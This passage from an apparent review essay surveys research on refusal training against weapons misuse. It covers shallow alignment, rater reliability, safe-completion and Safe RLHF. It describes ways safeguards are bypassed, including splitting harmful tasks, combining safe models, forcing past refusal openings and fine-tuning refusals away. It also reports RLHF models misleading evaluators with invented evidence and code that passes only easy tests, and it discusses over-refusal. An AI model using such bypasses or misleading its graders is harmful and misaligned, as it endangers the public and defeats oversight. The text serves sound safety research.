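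The argument is therefore strongest for skilled teams. The Soviet programme Biopreparat divided its work in much this way long before chatbots existed. Glukhov and colleagues note that Isaac Asimov found the same loophole in his fictional laws of robotics, which let several robots each take an innocent step towards poisoning someone.

If single answers are the wrong thing to judge, a developer could try to limit what a user learns in total. Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, propose a measure for this. Let p be the user's confidence in the correct answer to a forbidden question before using the model, and q the confidence afterwards. The leakage is

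q × log(q / p)

Someone who goes from 25% to 90% confidence has gained 0.9 × log(3.6), or about 1.15. In tests on multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology, harmless-looking questions drew out about twice as much information as direct attempts to break the model's refusals. The "users" were small language models, which knew less than a person might find with a search engine, so the result is weak evidence about uplift. But it does show that a model can pass a check on every answer and still reveal the information the check was meant to protect.

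Using this measure, Glukhov and colleagues also prove that any defence that guarantees a limit on leakage must make the model less useful. A student and a weapon maker may learn the same fact from the same answer, so limiting what the weapon maker can learn also limits what the student can learn.

Even a developer who tracked everything a user learned from one model wouldn't see what the user did with another. Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024), in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, point out that a harmful task may combine difficult but innocent parts with easy but malicious ones. A user can get the difficult parts from a capable model that refuses everything malicious, and the malicious parts from a weaker model with little misuse training. In one test, where the task was to write working code with a deliberate security flaw, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 2 70B together succeeded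 43% of the time, although neither managed more than about 3% alone.

The size of the gain depended heavily on which models were paired. One weaker model went from 25% alone to 31% with Opus. Another language model judged all the results. Still, Opus wrote only ordinary, secure code in these experiments, so even a perfect penalty on malicious answers would not have applied to anything it wrote.

### Purposes that aren't in the text

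Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*, argue more broadly that whether an answer does harm often depends on who asked for it and what they do next. The model has access to neither, so it lacks the information needed to decide correctly. Their example is a phishing email, which tricks people into opening a malicious link. The email itself may be an ordinary message about a deadline, with the malicious content only on the linked page, which is not shown to the model. The only way to guarantee that the model never writes a phishing email would be to stop it from writing emails at all.

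They apply the same reasoning to biological weapons. Most of a would-be attacker's questions would be about general biology, so a model that could never help one would have to refuse all bioengineering questions. They compare trying to build a model that nobody can misuse to trying to build a computer that is useless to criminals.

Narayanan and Kapoor themselves note exceptions to the argument. For example, sexual images of children are harmful whatever the user intends, so it makes sense to train models to refuse to make them. Cullen (2024) replies in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system around it, and that blanket statements against either don't help. Weapons requests seem to include both kinds of case. A model can refuse to write a complete plan for a chemical attack without knowing anything about the user, because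 such a plan has so few innocent uses, but it would be absurd to refuse a question about how cells grow. The hard cases are in between, and a skilled team trying to build a weapon has good reason to keep its requests there.

Part of the 2024 argument is also out of date. Narayanan and Kapoor said that information on making pathogens was readily available online and that the difficult steps were in the laboratory. Models have since become much better at helping with laboratory problems, as the virology troubleshooting results showed. This makes misuse training more important, but the model still has no more information about who is asking.

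Account reviews and trusted access give the company some of the context that the model lacks when it writes a single answer. Narayanan and Kapoor think that finding misuse afterwards is far easier than building safety into the model. That may be true, but a user designing a weapon keeps whatever the model supplied before the misuse was found.

### How far into an answer the training reaches

The fifth argument is about where in the answer training takes effect. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each one depends on those before it. The probability of a harmful answer is therefore

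P(harmful opening) × P(the rest, given that opening)

Training can bring the probability of a harmful answer close to zero by reducing only the probability of its opening. If it does, and something gets the model past that opening, the rest of the harmful answer is as likely as it was before training.

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, found that safety training had mainly changed the first few tokens of answers in two open-weight model families. They compared each trained model's token-by-token predictions with those of its pretrained version on 330 harmful requests paired with harmful answers. The predictions differed most over the first few tokens and much less after that. Llama 2's chat model began 96% of its answers to the harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize".

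A refusal-like opening was nearly enough by itself to prevent harmful answers. The pretrained Llama 2, which had no safety training, gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests, but to only 2.1% when the researchers started its answers with an apology and the words "but I cannot".

RLHF permits this shortcut because it scores only answers that the model writes. Once the model reliably opens with a refusal, it almost never produces a harmful opening, so the reward model can't penalise what would follow one. Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, add that a pretrained model can already continue a refusal well. The later tokens are therefore easy to predict, and training makes only small corrections there. Their proof assumes near-certain predictions, but the probabilities they measured were around 0.5, so it is better evidence for the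 tendency than for its exact size. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) instead attributes the pattern to early tokens receiving stronger corrections because they affect every later prediction.

Shallow training helps explain why several known attacks worked and why retraining can undo refusals so quickly. In one experiment by Qi and colleagues, six small updates on harmful examples raised the rate of harmful answers from 1.5% to 87.9%.

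This is the easiest of the five problems to fix. Qi and colleagues trained Llama 2 further on examples in which an answer starts out harmful and then turns into a refusal. Across eight tests of three kinds of attack, the extra training lowered success rates from 37–84% to 1–19% and made the model only slightly less helpful. The model was still vulnerable to deliberate retraining.

Later work has made the picture less bleak, though it hasn't overturned it:

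- *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) trained models in stages and measured how strongly they suppressed unsafe text between the 20th and 100th tokens. Average suppression was 9.0, against 3.3 with standard training. Even the standard training had some effect that deep in the answer.
- *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that models' internal signs of recognising harm become clearer as a harmful answer goes on, so the model may hold information that ordinary refusal training doesn't use.
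- *ShallowDefend* (2026) trained models to state a decision before replying. When the researchers replaced that decision with one to comply, the trained models still gave much safer replies than untrained ones, so the training had changed the reply as well as the decision.

However, *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) reviews studies that trace refusals to a small part of a model, in one case a single artificial neuron. Lyu and colleagues also found that an answer can turn harmful well into a long refusal, so protecting more of the opening isn't enough. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) cautions that such findings come from particular models and don't show that safety as a whole is just a filter attached at the end.

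Deeper training also doesn't prevent misuse when a user splits a harmful task into harmless parts or leaves out the context that would reveal the harm, because a model that would abandon a harmful answer at any point will still finish one that seems harmless.

### Raising the cost

A penalty could prevent many attacks even if it can be circumvented, just by making the model more troublesome to misuse than the alternatives. This is the best general reply to the residue argument, and how well it works depends on how the attacker tries to get around the penalty.

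Someone who simply repeats a request needs 1/p independent attempts on average, where p is the chance of success. Training that lowers p from 2.2% to 0.01% therefore raises the average from about 45 attempts to 10,000. For someone who can find the right prompt, Wolf and colleagues' formula implies that the prompt's length grows only with log(1/p), if we treat p as the weight of the bad part. The same improvement in training adds about one sentence to the prompt. Finding that sentence may take a lot of work, which the theorem doesn't measure, but one person can do the work and share the result.

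An unskilled person who gets an answer must also judge whether to believe it. If 45 attempts produce one reply that looks useful, a novice may waste months on errors that an expert might have spotted.

Refusals could also deter people, probably through the consequences that might follow rather than the refusal itself. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that the risk of losing an account or being prosecuted may discourage some attackers. This deterrent depends on the company keeping records and acting on them, so it offers little protection when someone runs an open-weight model on their own hardware.

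Even if most offenders are unskilled, as defenders of misuse training can argue, stopping them wouldn't necessarily prevent most of the harm from weapons that could kill thousands. If 99 of 100 would-be attackers are novices with almost no chance of success, the remaining one may account for most of the danger. It is plausible that most offenders are unskilled, but refusal records can't establish this because they contain mostly people who asked openly, and a skilled team may never trigger a refusal.

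### When layers multiply

The last reply is that no company relies on the penalty alone. Suppose the trained model gives a harmful answer on 2.2% of attempts and a classifier misses 5% of those answers. Then only 0.022 × 0.05, or 0.11%, of attempts succeed. Over 100 independent attempts, adding the classifier lowers the chance of at least one success from 89% to about 10%.

The multiplication is correct only if 5% is the classifier's failure rate on the answers that the model failed to refuse:

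P(both fail) = P(model fails) × P(classifier fails, given that the model failed)

Using the classifier's failure rate on all harmful requests instead can give a badly wrong estimate. Suppose 95 of 100 harmful requests are open about their purpose, and the model and the classifier each stop all of those and miss the other five. Multiplying their 5% failure rates predicts that one request in 400 will get through. In fact five in 100 do, which is 20 times as many, and adding a third safeguard that misses the same five would not change that.

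Safeguards are likely to miss the same cases when developers build them from the same examples, written policy or underlying model. Jones and colleagues mention earlier work suggesting that different models' failures are correlated. The levelling-off that Dutt and colleagues observed could have a similar cause, since more attempts by a filter don't help with answers it can't recognise as harmful.

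Safeguards work better together when they use different information. An identity check can exclude someone whose questions look innocent. An investigator can notice a pattern across weeks of requests, and a firm that makes DNA to order can recognise a dangerous sequence without knowing whether a chatbot was involved. These safeguards may still all fail against a state programme whose staff have genuine credentials, ask ordinary scientific questions and get their materials from the state.

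## Studies of the raters: agreement and expertise

The raters are rarely scientists, and some spend only a couple of minutes on each conversation, so they may not recognise dangerous technical help. The arguments from theory mostly leave out this problem because they are based on the assumption that the ratings are correct.

### Who the raters are

Much of the early work relied on crowdworkers, people who do short paid tasks online. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic hired 324 of them in the United States to provoke its models into bad behaviour. Most earned between $7.50 and $9.50 for five conversations, and about 50 of them produced 80% of the 38,961 attacks. The researchers deliberately left "harmful" undefined. Bai and colleagues used data of this kind to train Anthropic's helpful and harmless assistant. They selected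 workers mainly for their writing ability and did not check how well the workers judged harm.

In *BeaverTails*, Ji, Liu and colleagues (2023) gave their raters much more guidance. The Peking University team employed about 70 full-time crowdworkers with at least a college education. The public dataset has 361,903 comparisons between answers and 333,963 question-answer pairs with safety labels, though only 99,734 of the pairs are distinct. *BeaverTails* calls the comparisons "expert comparison data", but they were made by the crowdworkers, whose expertise was in labelling text.

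The raters checked each question and answer for 14 kinds of harm, one of which covers drugs, weapons and banned substances. Their instructions were to judge the question and answer together, because a good answer can defuse a bad question, and to ignore whether the answer was true, except on matters of law, morality or personal safety. If two answers seemed about equally safe, the raters had to prefer the one with more objective evidence, a more neutral stance and less ambiguous wording. This rule is reasonable for an argument about gun control, but if a rater has missed the danger in a chemistry answer, it favours qualities that would make the answer more useful to a weapon maker.

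Reading harmful material all day can also be hard on people. Ganguli and colleagues gave reviewers warnings, previews that let them skip a conversation, and a group chat with the research staff. In an optional survey, the reviewers mostly reported little negative emotion, and some said informally that the work was fun. These reports are weak evidence about people who do such work for years, partly because anyone who found it distressing could skip the survey or leave.

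### How much the raters agree

The simplest measure of agreement is the percentage of answers that two raters label the same way, but this can be misleading when harm is rare. Suppose two raters each read 100 answers and each mark 10 as harmful, with only five answers in common. They agree on 90 of the 100. However, two people who each flagged 10 answers at random would agree 82% of the time, because 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.82. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

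kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Here kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Researchers often describe values above 0.6 as substantial agreement. The two raters agreed 90% of the time, yet each passed half of the answers the other thought harmful.

Ji and colleagues report that raters agreed on 81.68% of safety labels. Because 55.36% of the labels were "unsafe", chance agreement would be about 51%, which gives a kappa of roughly 0.63. The raters found it much harder to judge which of two answers was less harmful, and agreed on only 60.91% of those comparisons.

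That lower figure matters because reward models learn from comparisons. If all the pairs were equally hard, 61% agreement would mean that about 73% of raters preferred one answer and 27% the other, since 0.73² + 0.27² is about 0.61. In the forged-note example, a preference of that strength cut the probability of the harmful answer only from 90% to 77%. Real pairs vary in difficulty, so the average includes some easy choices and some on which raters split almost evenly.

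Agreement depends heavily on the material:

- Ganguli and colleagues asked three reviewers how successful each of 1,000 attacks had been. On a yes-or-no scale, the reviewers reached 0.55 on Fleiss's kappa, a version for more than two raters. With the original attacker included and a five-point scale, agreement fell to 0.32.
- In *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026), two evaluators disagreed about harm in only 32 of 720 English answers.
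- *Paved with True Intents* (2026) concentrated on borderline prompts that a strong safety classifier had got wrong. Kappa was 0.55, and 27.5% of the prompts switched between harmful and harmless when people labelled them again.

Raters can therefore be fairly consistent on clear cases. Prompts about dual-use science are more likely to resemble the borderline ones, although none of these figures is specific to dual-use science.

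*Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren and colleagues, 2026) attributes disagreement among raters to mistakes in doing the task, vague policies, and real differences in values. Better training helps with mistakes and clearer wording with vague policies, but neither settles a difference in values. To measure such differences, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *DICES Dataset*, had 123 Americans of varied age, sex and ethnicity judge the same 350 chatbot conversations, and later excluded 19 for poor work. Ethnic groups differed in how much their members agreed with one another, though which group agreed most depended on the statistic. Such differences matter a great deal when raters judge an offensive joke, but their scientific training probably matters more when they judge a laboratory procedure.

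Averaging over many raters removes some of their individual errors. Bai and colleagues found that Anthropic's researchers agreed with its crowdworkers on only about 63% of comparisons. The largest reward model, trained on the crowdworkers' choices, matched the researchers' choices slightly more often than the crowdworkers did, perhaps because individual errors had partly cancelled out. Averaging doesn't remove mistakes that most raters share, such as those caused by not knowing virology, so a group of lay raters could agree perfectly that a dangerous answer is harmless.

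### What lay raters miss

Lay raters can see that a request sounds violent, but they usually can't tell whether a technical answer to it is correct, complete or new.

Ganguli and colleagues noticed that some of their crowdworkers had asked for help with explosives or illegal drugs, and the researchers didn't know whether those workers could judge the replies. They also asked workers to rate how harmful and how actionable the answers were, but saw no clear signal in the ratings and didn't report them.

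The DICES data allow a comparison between ordinary raters and trust-and-safety experts at Google. An expert labelled each conversation, and a pool of five others checked the label. The expert label differed from the crowd's majority vote on 34% of conversations. Judged by the expert label, the crowd missed an unsafe conversation in 30% of cases and wrongly flagged a safe one in 4%. But these experts knew Google's safety rules rather than chemistry, and the most common topics were race, politics and gender.

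*When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025) found a similar gap in a very different skill. Experts and crowdworkers judged the same supportive conversations. In 48% of cases where the experts considered a reply dismissive, at least one crowdworker read it as validating or understanding, whereas no two experts disagreed in that way.

The best evidence on technical harm shows that judging it properly takes a lot of work. In *SciHazard*, Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026) had three doctoral candidates with relevant expertise assess answers to 173 hazardous scientific queries. The candidates checked facts, worked out what each answer would let someone do, and looked for the steps that would hold a user back. Each sample took 1.47 hours on average, plus more time for review, whereas the median DICES rater spent two minutes on a conversation.

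Even so, the specialists didn't agree very well when they gave a single score for overall harm. Krippendorff's alpha, another measure of agreement that corrects for chance, was 0.57. Agreement was much higher when they scored two questions separately: whether someone could carry out the instructions (0.81) and whether the answer added danger beyond what was already public (0.77). Li and colleagues think the experts weighed the two questions differently in the overall score. If so, a developer who asks specialists only which answer is "more harmful" misses some of what they know.

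None of these studies had lay raters and weapons specialists judge the same technical answers, so the size of the gap between their judgments is uncertain. A hurried lay rater may mark down a leaflet about which cleaning products never to mix because it is full of words like "toxic" and "deadly", yet accept a page of dangerous laboratory settings because it is dry and looks like homework.

There is some evidence for the first error, marking harmless text as harmful. Berlin and Swanda (2026), in *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation*, found that human raters with a detailed rulebook still flagged things that merely looked bad, such as political criticism of public figures. Oesterling and colleagues note that raters may also judge the user's question instead of the reply, so a harmless answer to an alarming question can get a bad score.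 A model trained on such labels would learn to over-refuse. The second error, passing harmful text that looks harmless, is more serious for weapons, since the reward model would learn to favour calm, detailed help with designing them.

### When training makes errors harder to see

Training can also make raters worse at their job, because it rewards whatever gets their approval. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested this with two small models. One answered questions about long passages and argued for its answers, and the other wrote programs. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to check each answer against the passage. Ten students who knew Python had ten minutes to check each program and could run their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct judgements.

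After RLHF, the evaluators approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of the models' work, but the work was barely more correct. The share of wrong answers they approved rose from 41.0% to 65.1% in one version of the reading task, and the share of wrong programs they approved rose by 18.3 points. The reading model had learned to invent or cherry-pick evidence, and the programming model wrote faulty code that passed the simple tests people tended to try.

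The time limits were tight, and the models are small by current standards. For programming, the researchers also used an artificial reward, which a program earned by passing the two easiest tests. This encourages code that is good at passing easy tests. However, the reward's correlation with human judgements (0.59) was almost as high as the correlation between the evaluators' own judgements (0.63).

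The later study *Machine Bullshit* (2025) found a similar pattern in how models phrase things. RLHF raised the share of top-rated answers to more than 80%, but it also increased empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims, and true statements chosen to mislead.

These experiments were about truth rather than harm. By the same logic, training a model on the ratings of people who judge harm by appearances should produce answers that look harmless whether or not they are, but neither study tested that. Training that makes wrong answers sound right may even have a small safety benefit, because such answers would mislead a novice trying to make a weapon.

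### Rules, specialists and model graders

Better procedures help raters agree. Ji and colleagues at first asked raters to judge safety and rank the answers in one step, and disagreements made much of the ranking data unusable. After they split the safety judgement into the 14 kinds of harm, agreement in their quality checks rose by about 15%.

Models may follow long rules more faithfully than people do. Berlin and Swanda, who work for Cisco's AI security business, gave three people and three leading models the same rulebooks. For non-violent crime, the people disagreed on 301 of every 1,000 conversations and the models on 84. For harassment, the figures were much closer, at 43 and 38. The test didn't cover weapons, and three models can agree because they share a mistake. Still, a specialist's rule helps little if raters forget it or replace it with their own intuition, and models seem less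 prone to do so.

Specialists could also rate the answers themselves, but they are slow. At the pace of Li and colleagues, going through every distinct question-answer pair in BeaverTails once would take about 147,000 hours, or more than 70 years of full-time work. Most of those answers don't need a scientist, so a company could save its specialists for the technical ones. Ganguli and colleagues suggested letting crowdworkers flag conversations that need expert judgement. That should work for a request about bombs but is less likely to for one that looks like a biology student's question.

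Model graders are fast enough to score everything, but their accuracy also depends on the material. In *IndicSafe* (2026), a model's agreement with human raters was 0.71 on harmful instructions but 0.56 on ambiguous prompts. In *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026), agreement between pairs of automated safety judges was only 0.47 to 0.66.

Scientific answers are harder for these methods to grade. Li and colleagues compared several existing methods with their experts and found agreement of only 0.15 to 0.44, on a form of kappa that gives partial credit for near misses. Some graders made errors one would expect from a lay rater. When the researchers changed critical values so that a procedure would no longer work, graders that gave a single overall score hardly changed it. Adding safety warnings to an answer sharply lowered another grader's harm score, although the harmful content was the same.

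The researchers' own grader did much better, with agreement of 0.77. It first lists what a workable answer would have to contain and checks the answer against that list, then searches for each technical claim to see how much is already public. Part of its lead may come from the way they set up the comparison, because the experts used the same scoring scheme as the new grader, while the older graders used other definitions of harm. But the improvement suggests that a model with a good checklist and outside sources can make some judgements that a lay rater can't.

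*FUSE* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares three experts' ratings with a model grader's on chemical and biological risks. The experts agreed closely on how harmful answers were, with a correlation of 0.85. The model grader put the answers in a broadly similar order (a rank correlation of 0.63) but scored them 18.4 points higher on a 100-point scale. It also overestimated, by 23.8 points, how well models held out against repeated pressure. Overestimating the harm of every answer equally would do little damage in RLHF, where only differences between scores matter. Errors in the order are worse, because training would favour some answers that the experts consider more dangerous than the alternatives.

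## Training experiments: penalising the request or the answer

If two people ask for the same hazardous information, a model trained to refuse may help the one who sounds innocent and turn away the other. OpenAI's o3, which had learned to detect danger from the wording of a request, did this with the two pyrotechnics questions that Yuan and colleagues reported in August 2025. It answered the neutral version, which its written reasoning treated as an ordinary technical calculation. It refused the more suspicious version after citing the rule against helping with explosive devices.

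Developers can instead train a model by penalising what its answer contains. OpenAI used its version of this method, called safe-completion, for GPT-5. When GPT-5 got the neutral question, it withheld the details, referred the user to professional standards and manufacturers' data, and offered some harmless help.

### Three ways to respond

Safe-completion builds on deliberative alignment, the method OpenAI used to teach o1 and o3 its safety policy. The model still begins by training on example answers, but the examples now teach something different. Under the older method, the model learned to decide whether to comply or refuse. Now it learns to choose between three responses:

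- A direct answer, if the request is harmless.
- A partial answer, if the subject is restricted but not forbidden. It gives general guidance and leaves out the details someone would need to act on it.
- A refusal with redirection, if the model can't safely help with any part of the request. It briefly explains why and suggests an alternative.

OpenAI also rewrote its policy on illicit activity. Previously, the model had to refuse if the user seemed to want advice or instructions for wrongdoing. The new policy bars answers that would make the wrongdoing materially easier, for instance by giving steps, solving a practical problem or disclosing sensitive data. A user who asks how car thieves work can get a broad overview of well-known methods.

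The user's intent matters only when they say they want to cause harm. If someone says they want to blow up a building, the model should decline to give them even general information it would give anyone else.

### Multiplying safety by helpfulness

The example answers give the model a starting point, and reinforcement learning then refines its behaviour. One reward model gives each answer a safety score, s, and another gives it a helpfulness score, h. Both run from 0 to 1, and the reward is their product:

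r = h × s

An answer that fully complies with the policy gets s = 1, a severe or definite violation gets 0, and a borderline or minor violation gets a value in between. An answer can count as helpful directly, by doing what the user asked, or indirectly, by explaining a refusal well or suggesting something safer.

Suppose a model writes four different answers to one dual-use request. With invented scores, the rewards might be:

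| Answer | Helpfulness h | Safety s | Reward r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full and unsafe | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bare refusal | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.20 |
| Safe general help | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.60 |
| More detailed, borderline | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.63 |

Multiplying the scores prevents helpfulness from making up for a severe violation. If the reward were h + 0.5 × s, the full unsafe answer would earn 1 and the bare refusal 0.7. A developer who adds the scores, as Mu and colleagues did with their rule-based rewards, has to make the safety weight large enough that the unsafe answer doesn't earn more. Multiplying also encourages the model to do more than refuse, since safe general help earns three times as much as a bare refusal.

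However, the borderline answer earns slightly more than the safe one, because its extra usefulness outweighs its violation. The safe answer would earn more only if the borderline answer's safety score fell below 0.6 / 0.9, or about 0.67. Training with this reward can therefore push a model towards mild violations. That may be tolerable for questions about car theft, but with a biological weapon a little extra detail could matter a great deal. The developer would want the safety score to drop steeply as soon as an answer became useful to an attacker, but the formula doesn't guarantee this.

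The grader that assigns the safety score must also recognise the harm. If it gives the full unsafe answer a safety score of 1, that answer earns the highest reward of the four. Scoring the answer gives the grader more information than scoring the request, but the grader still has to understand the science.

### What OpenAI measured

To isolate the effect of the method, Yuan and colleagues trained two versions of a model similar to o4-mini, one of OpenAI's smaller reasoning models. They trained one version to refuse and gave the other safe-completion training, keeping the architecture, pretraining text and amount of safety training the same. The researchers also compared o3 with GPT-5 Thinking, the reasoning version of GPT-5. That comparison is more realistic but much harder to interpret, because the two products differ in design, training data and general ability.

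The main test used about 9,000 safety-related prompts from real ChatGPT conversations, two-thirds of them about illicit activity. Each model answered every prompt four times, and a reasoning model graded the answers. In the matched pair, safe-completion training made answers to dual-use prompts safer and left overall safety on malicious prompts about the same. The safe-completion model's safe answers to malicious prompts scored more than a point higher than the other model's on a four-point helpfulness scale, because it offered cautions and alternatives where the other model only refused.

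In the only controlled comparison involving people who openly want to do something illegal, the safe-completion model did slightly worse than its refusal-trained counterpart. The malicious prompts concerned illicit activity, a category that includes biological and chemical weapons. Yuan and colleagues mention this result only in a footnote and say that the additional failures were probably less severe. This is plausible, because a reward that tolerates mild violations should produce more of them.

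On 620 prompts about biological risk, the matched models were about equally safe, and the safe-completion model was roughly half a point more helpful. Biologists could therefore get more help with no measured loss of safety. The result doesn't show that safe-completion reduces the number of unsafe answers about biology.

The figures for the finished products look more impressive. GPT-5 Thinking was both safer and more helpful than o3 on the biology prompts, and its unsafe answers were usually less harmful. The grader rated 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe biology answers as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's. Safe-completion training also made the unsafe answers milder in the matched pair, so it probably explains some of the difference between the products, but GPT-5's other improvements may explain a good deal of it too.

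All of these results come from automatic graders, which may make some of the same errors as the reward models used in training. Yuan and colleagues therefore also asked people to compare answers to 2,000 prompts about illicit activity. Three to five reviewers made each comparison, using their own judgement and without seeing OpenAI's policy.

| Reviewers' judgement | Refusal-trained twin | Safe-completion twin | o3 | GPT-5 Thinking |
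|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rated safe | 87% | 90% | 85% | 90% |
| More helpful of the pair | 30% | 53% | 32% | 56% |

The reviewers also rated a third fewer answers as clearly unsafe in the matched pair. Their judgements are good evidence that people prefer this style of answer and don't find it more dangerous, but weaker evidence about weapons, because OpenAI recruited the reviewers for their strong record on knowledge work rather than for expertise in microbiology or chemistry.

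### When general help is still harmful

Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues (2026) found in *OpenSafeIntent* that general answers often aren't safer than detailed ones, although safe-completion relies partly on the assumption that they are. The researchers wrote 115 sets of prompts, each with a harmless, an ambiguous and a malicious version of the same task, and gave them to 20 models. They sorted the answers to the ambiguous prompts by the type of help provided. An automatic grader judged 58% of the general answers unsafe, compared with 52% of the answers that simply did what the user asked. It judged only 19% unsafe when the model turned the request into a safer task and gave concrete help with that.

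This isn't a controlled comparison, because the type of answer was left to the models. They may have given general answers mainly to the riskiest prompts, which would make such answers look worse than they are. Still, a general explanation can reveal a useful mechanism or weak point without giving any steps. Developers who assume general answers are safe and reward them could train a model to give that kind of help.

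GPT-5.4, a later OpenAI model with safe-completion training, had the best combined score for safety and helpfulness of the 20, but it still gave unsafe answers to some ambiguous prompts. When Uppaal and colleagues showed it those prompts again and asked what kind of response was appropriate, it often recommended a limited answer or a refusal. More training in spotting dangerous requests wouldn't fix this, because the model had recognised the risk but didn't apply this when answering. Training that scores the finished answer might fix it.

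Across all 20 models, only 53% of ambiguous prompts got safe answers every time the researchers reworded them. The grader, Claude Sonnet 4.6, was also least accurate on these prompts. Its harm scores differed from human scores by an average of 0.78 on a scale from 0 to 3, about twice its overall error. The human scores came from four computer science students, so they are a limited check on answers about hazardous substances, one of the areas where models were least consistent.

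A request can also imply a harmful purpose without stating it. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) tested two safety-trained versions of a small reasoning model. Both always responded safely to explicit harmful requests. When they had to infer the harmful aim, 18% of one version's responses and 45% of the other's were unsafe. The version with the 45% rate had been trained on STAR-1's policy-based examples, which weren't enough to prevent these failures. Scoring the answer might help, because a harmful answer can make explicit what the request only implied, but the experiment didn't test this.

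### Setting a limit on harm

Safe-completion training can reward a model for a slightly more harmful answer if it is also more helpful. Another approach is to set a limit on harm and make the model as helpful as possible within it. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2024) did this using data from crowdworkers, who ranked answers separately for helpfulness and harm and labelled each one safe or unsafe.

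The researchers fitted a reward model to the helpfulness rankings and a cost model to the harm judgements. The cost model gives unsafe answers a score above zero and safe answers a score below zero, so zero is the natural limit. Ideally, no answer would ever exceed it. Dai and colleagues considered this too hard to guarantee with reinforcement learning and settled for a limit on the average:

maximise average reward R, subject to average cost C + d ≤ 0

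Here d sets how strict the limit is. During training, each answer's score is in effect R − λ × C, where λ is the current weight on harm. The algorithm raises λ while the average C is above the limit and lowers it when the average is safely below.

Suppose a forged doctor's note has a reward of 3 and a cost of 2, and a refusal has a reward of 1 and a cost of −1. When λ is 0, the note scores 3 and the refusal scores 1. When λ is 1, the note scores 1 and the refusal scores 2. The scores are equal when λ is two-thirds.

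After three rounds of this training, the share of answers that human labellers considered harmful fell from 53.08% to 2.45%, and the model also became more helpful. It had started as Alpaca-7B, a small model that readily gave harmful answers, and the researchers kept adding prompts that had exposed its weaknesses. The results therefore show that the whole procedure works on a badly behaved model, but the limit may account for only part of the drop.

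Comparisons within the study are better evidence about the method itself. Dai and colleagues tried seven fixed penalties for harm. The highest and lowest improved either helpfulness or safety at the expense of the other, and even the moderate ones did worse than a penalty that adjusted during training. Raters also agreed more often when they judged helpfulness and safety separately (69% and 67% of comparisons) than when they gave a single overall preference (62%).

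A limit on average harm works poorly for weapons, because many harmless answers can offset one very harmful answer. If 99 answers each have a cost of −1 and one has a cost of 50, the average is −0.49, which is within the limit when d is zero.

Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, point out that Safe RLHF doesn't guarantee even the average. Their version sets a stricter limit during training and then tests the model on data it hasn't trained on. The test calculates a cautious estimate of the average cost:

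upper bound = mean cost + t × standard deviation / √m

Here, m is the number of test answers, and t is about 1.65 for 95% confidence. The procedure rejects the model if the upper bound is above zero. For example, if the mean cost is −0.2 and the standard deviation is 2, the model fails with 100 test answers because the upper bound is 0.13, but passes with 1,000 because the bound falls to −0.10.

This is a sensible precaution against declaring a model safe on thin evidence. But the guarantee covers only the average score from a learned cost model, on prompts like those in the test. If the raters didn't recognise dangerous chemistry, the cost model probably won't detect it, and a model that gives it out could pass the test.

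### Whether refusals survive other training

Developers may teach a model to refuse and then train it to solve mathematical problems, write code or use tools. The later training can weaken the refusals even if its data are harmless.

*Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (Cho, Song and colleagues, 2025) explains why some of this training might not damage safety. It studies reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, where a correct solution earns 1 and a wrong one 0. As in RLHF, the ideal result multiplies the old probability of each type of answer by an exponential factor, here exp(g/β), where g is the answer's chance of being correct. If g is unrelated to safety, this factor is the same on average for safe and unsafe answers, so the overall level of safety doesn't change.

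The experiments partly support this. The researchers compared several Qwen models before and after this kind of training, using five sets of harmful prompts. The rate of harmful answers fell by about 3 percentage points on average, but it rose by about 25 points in two models that other groups had trained to imitate worked solutions.

The average is better than the results for models that already refused well, because some of the improvement came from a mathematics model that had been answering most of the harmful prompts in the largest set. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct refused far more often, but its rate of harmful answers on that set rose from 9.9% to 15.7% after mathematics training, although it changed little on the four smaller sets.

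The evidence is more mixed for agents, which are models that carry out tasks with tools such as a web browser. In *Agentic Reinforcement Learning for Search Misaligns Instruction-Tuning*, Yang, Padarha and colleagues (2025) trained models to answer questions by searching. Their Qwen model's refusal score on ordinary harmful requests rose from 91.8 to 92.5 out of 100 after the training. But under adversarial pressure, the trained models' searches became much less safe. The researchers restored the earlier level of safety, without making the model's answers less accurate, by penalising it whenever its internal activity moved towards a pattern associated with harmful searches.

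*Beyond Task Completion* (2026) found that computer-operating agents trained only on examples of completed tasks avoided harm in 6.7% of safety tests, because nothing in the examples taught them when to stop. Adding examples of agents working safely around a risk raised this to 13% and the success rate on ordinary tasks from 49% to 53%. Adding refusals as well gave a better balance between safety and task success, mainly by teaching the agents when to stop.

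*Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) found that when agents received safety training first and helpfulness training afterwards, the safety gains lasted. This differs from most earlier results, perhaps because safety and helpfulness overlap more when an agent is carrying out a task. Refusals can therefore survive later training, but developers can't assume that they will.

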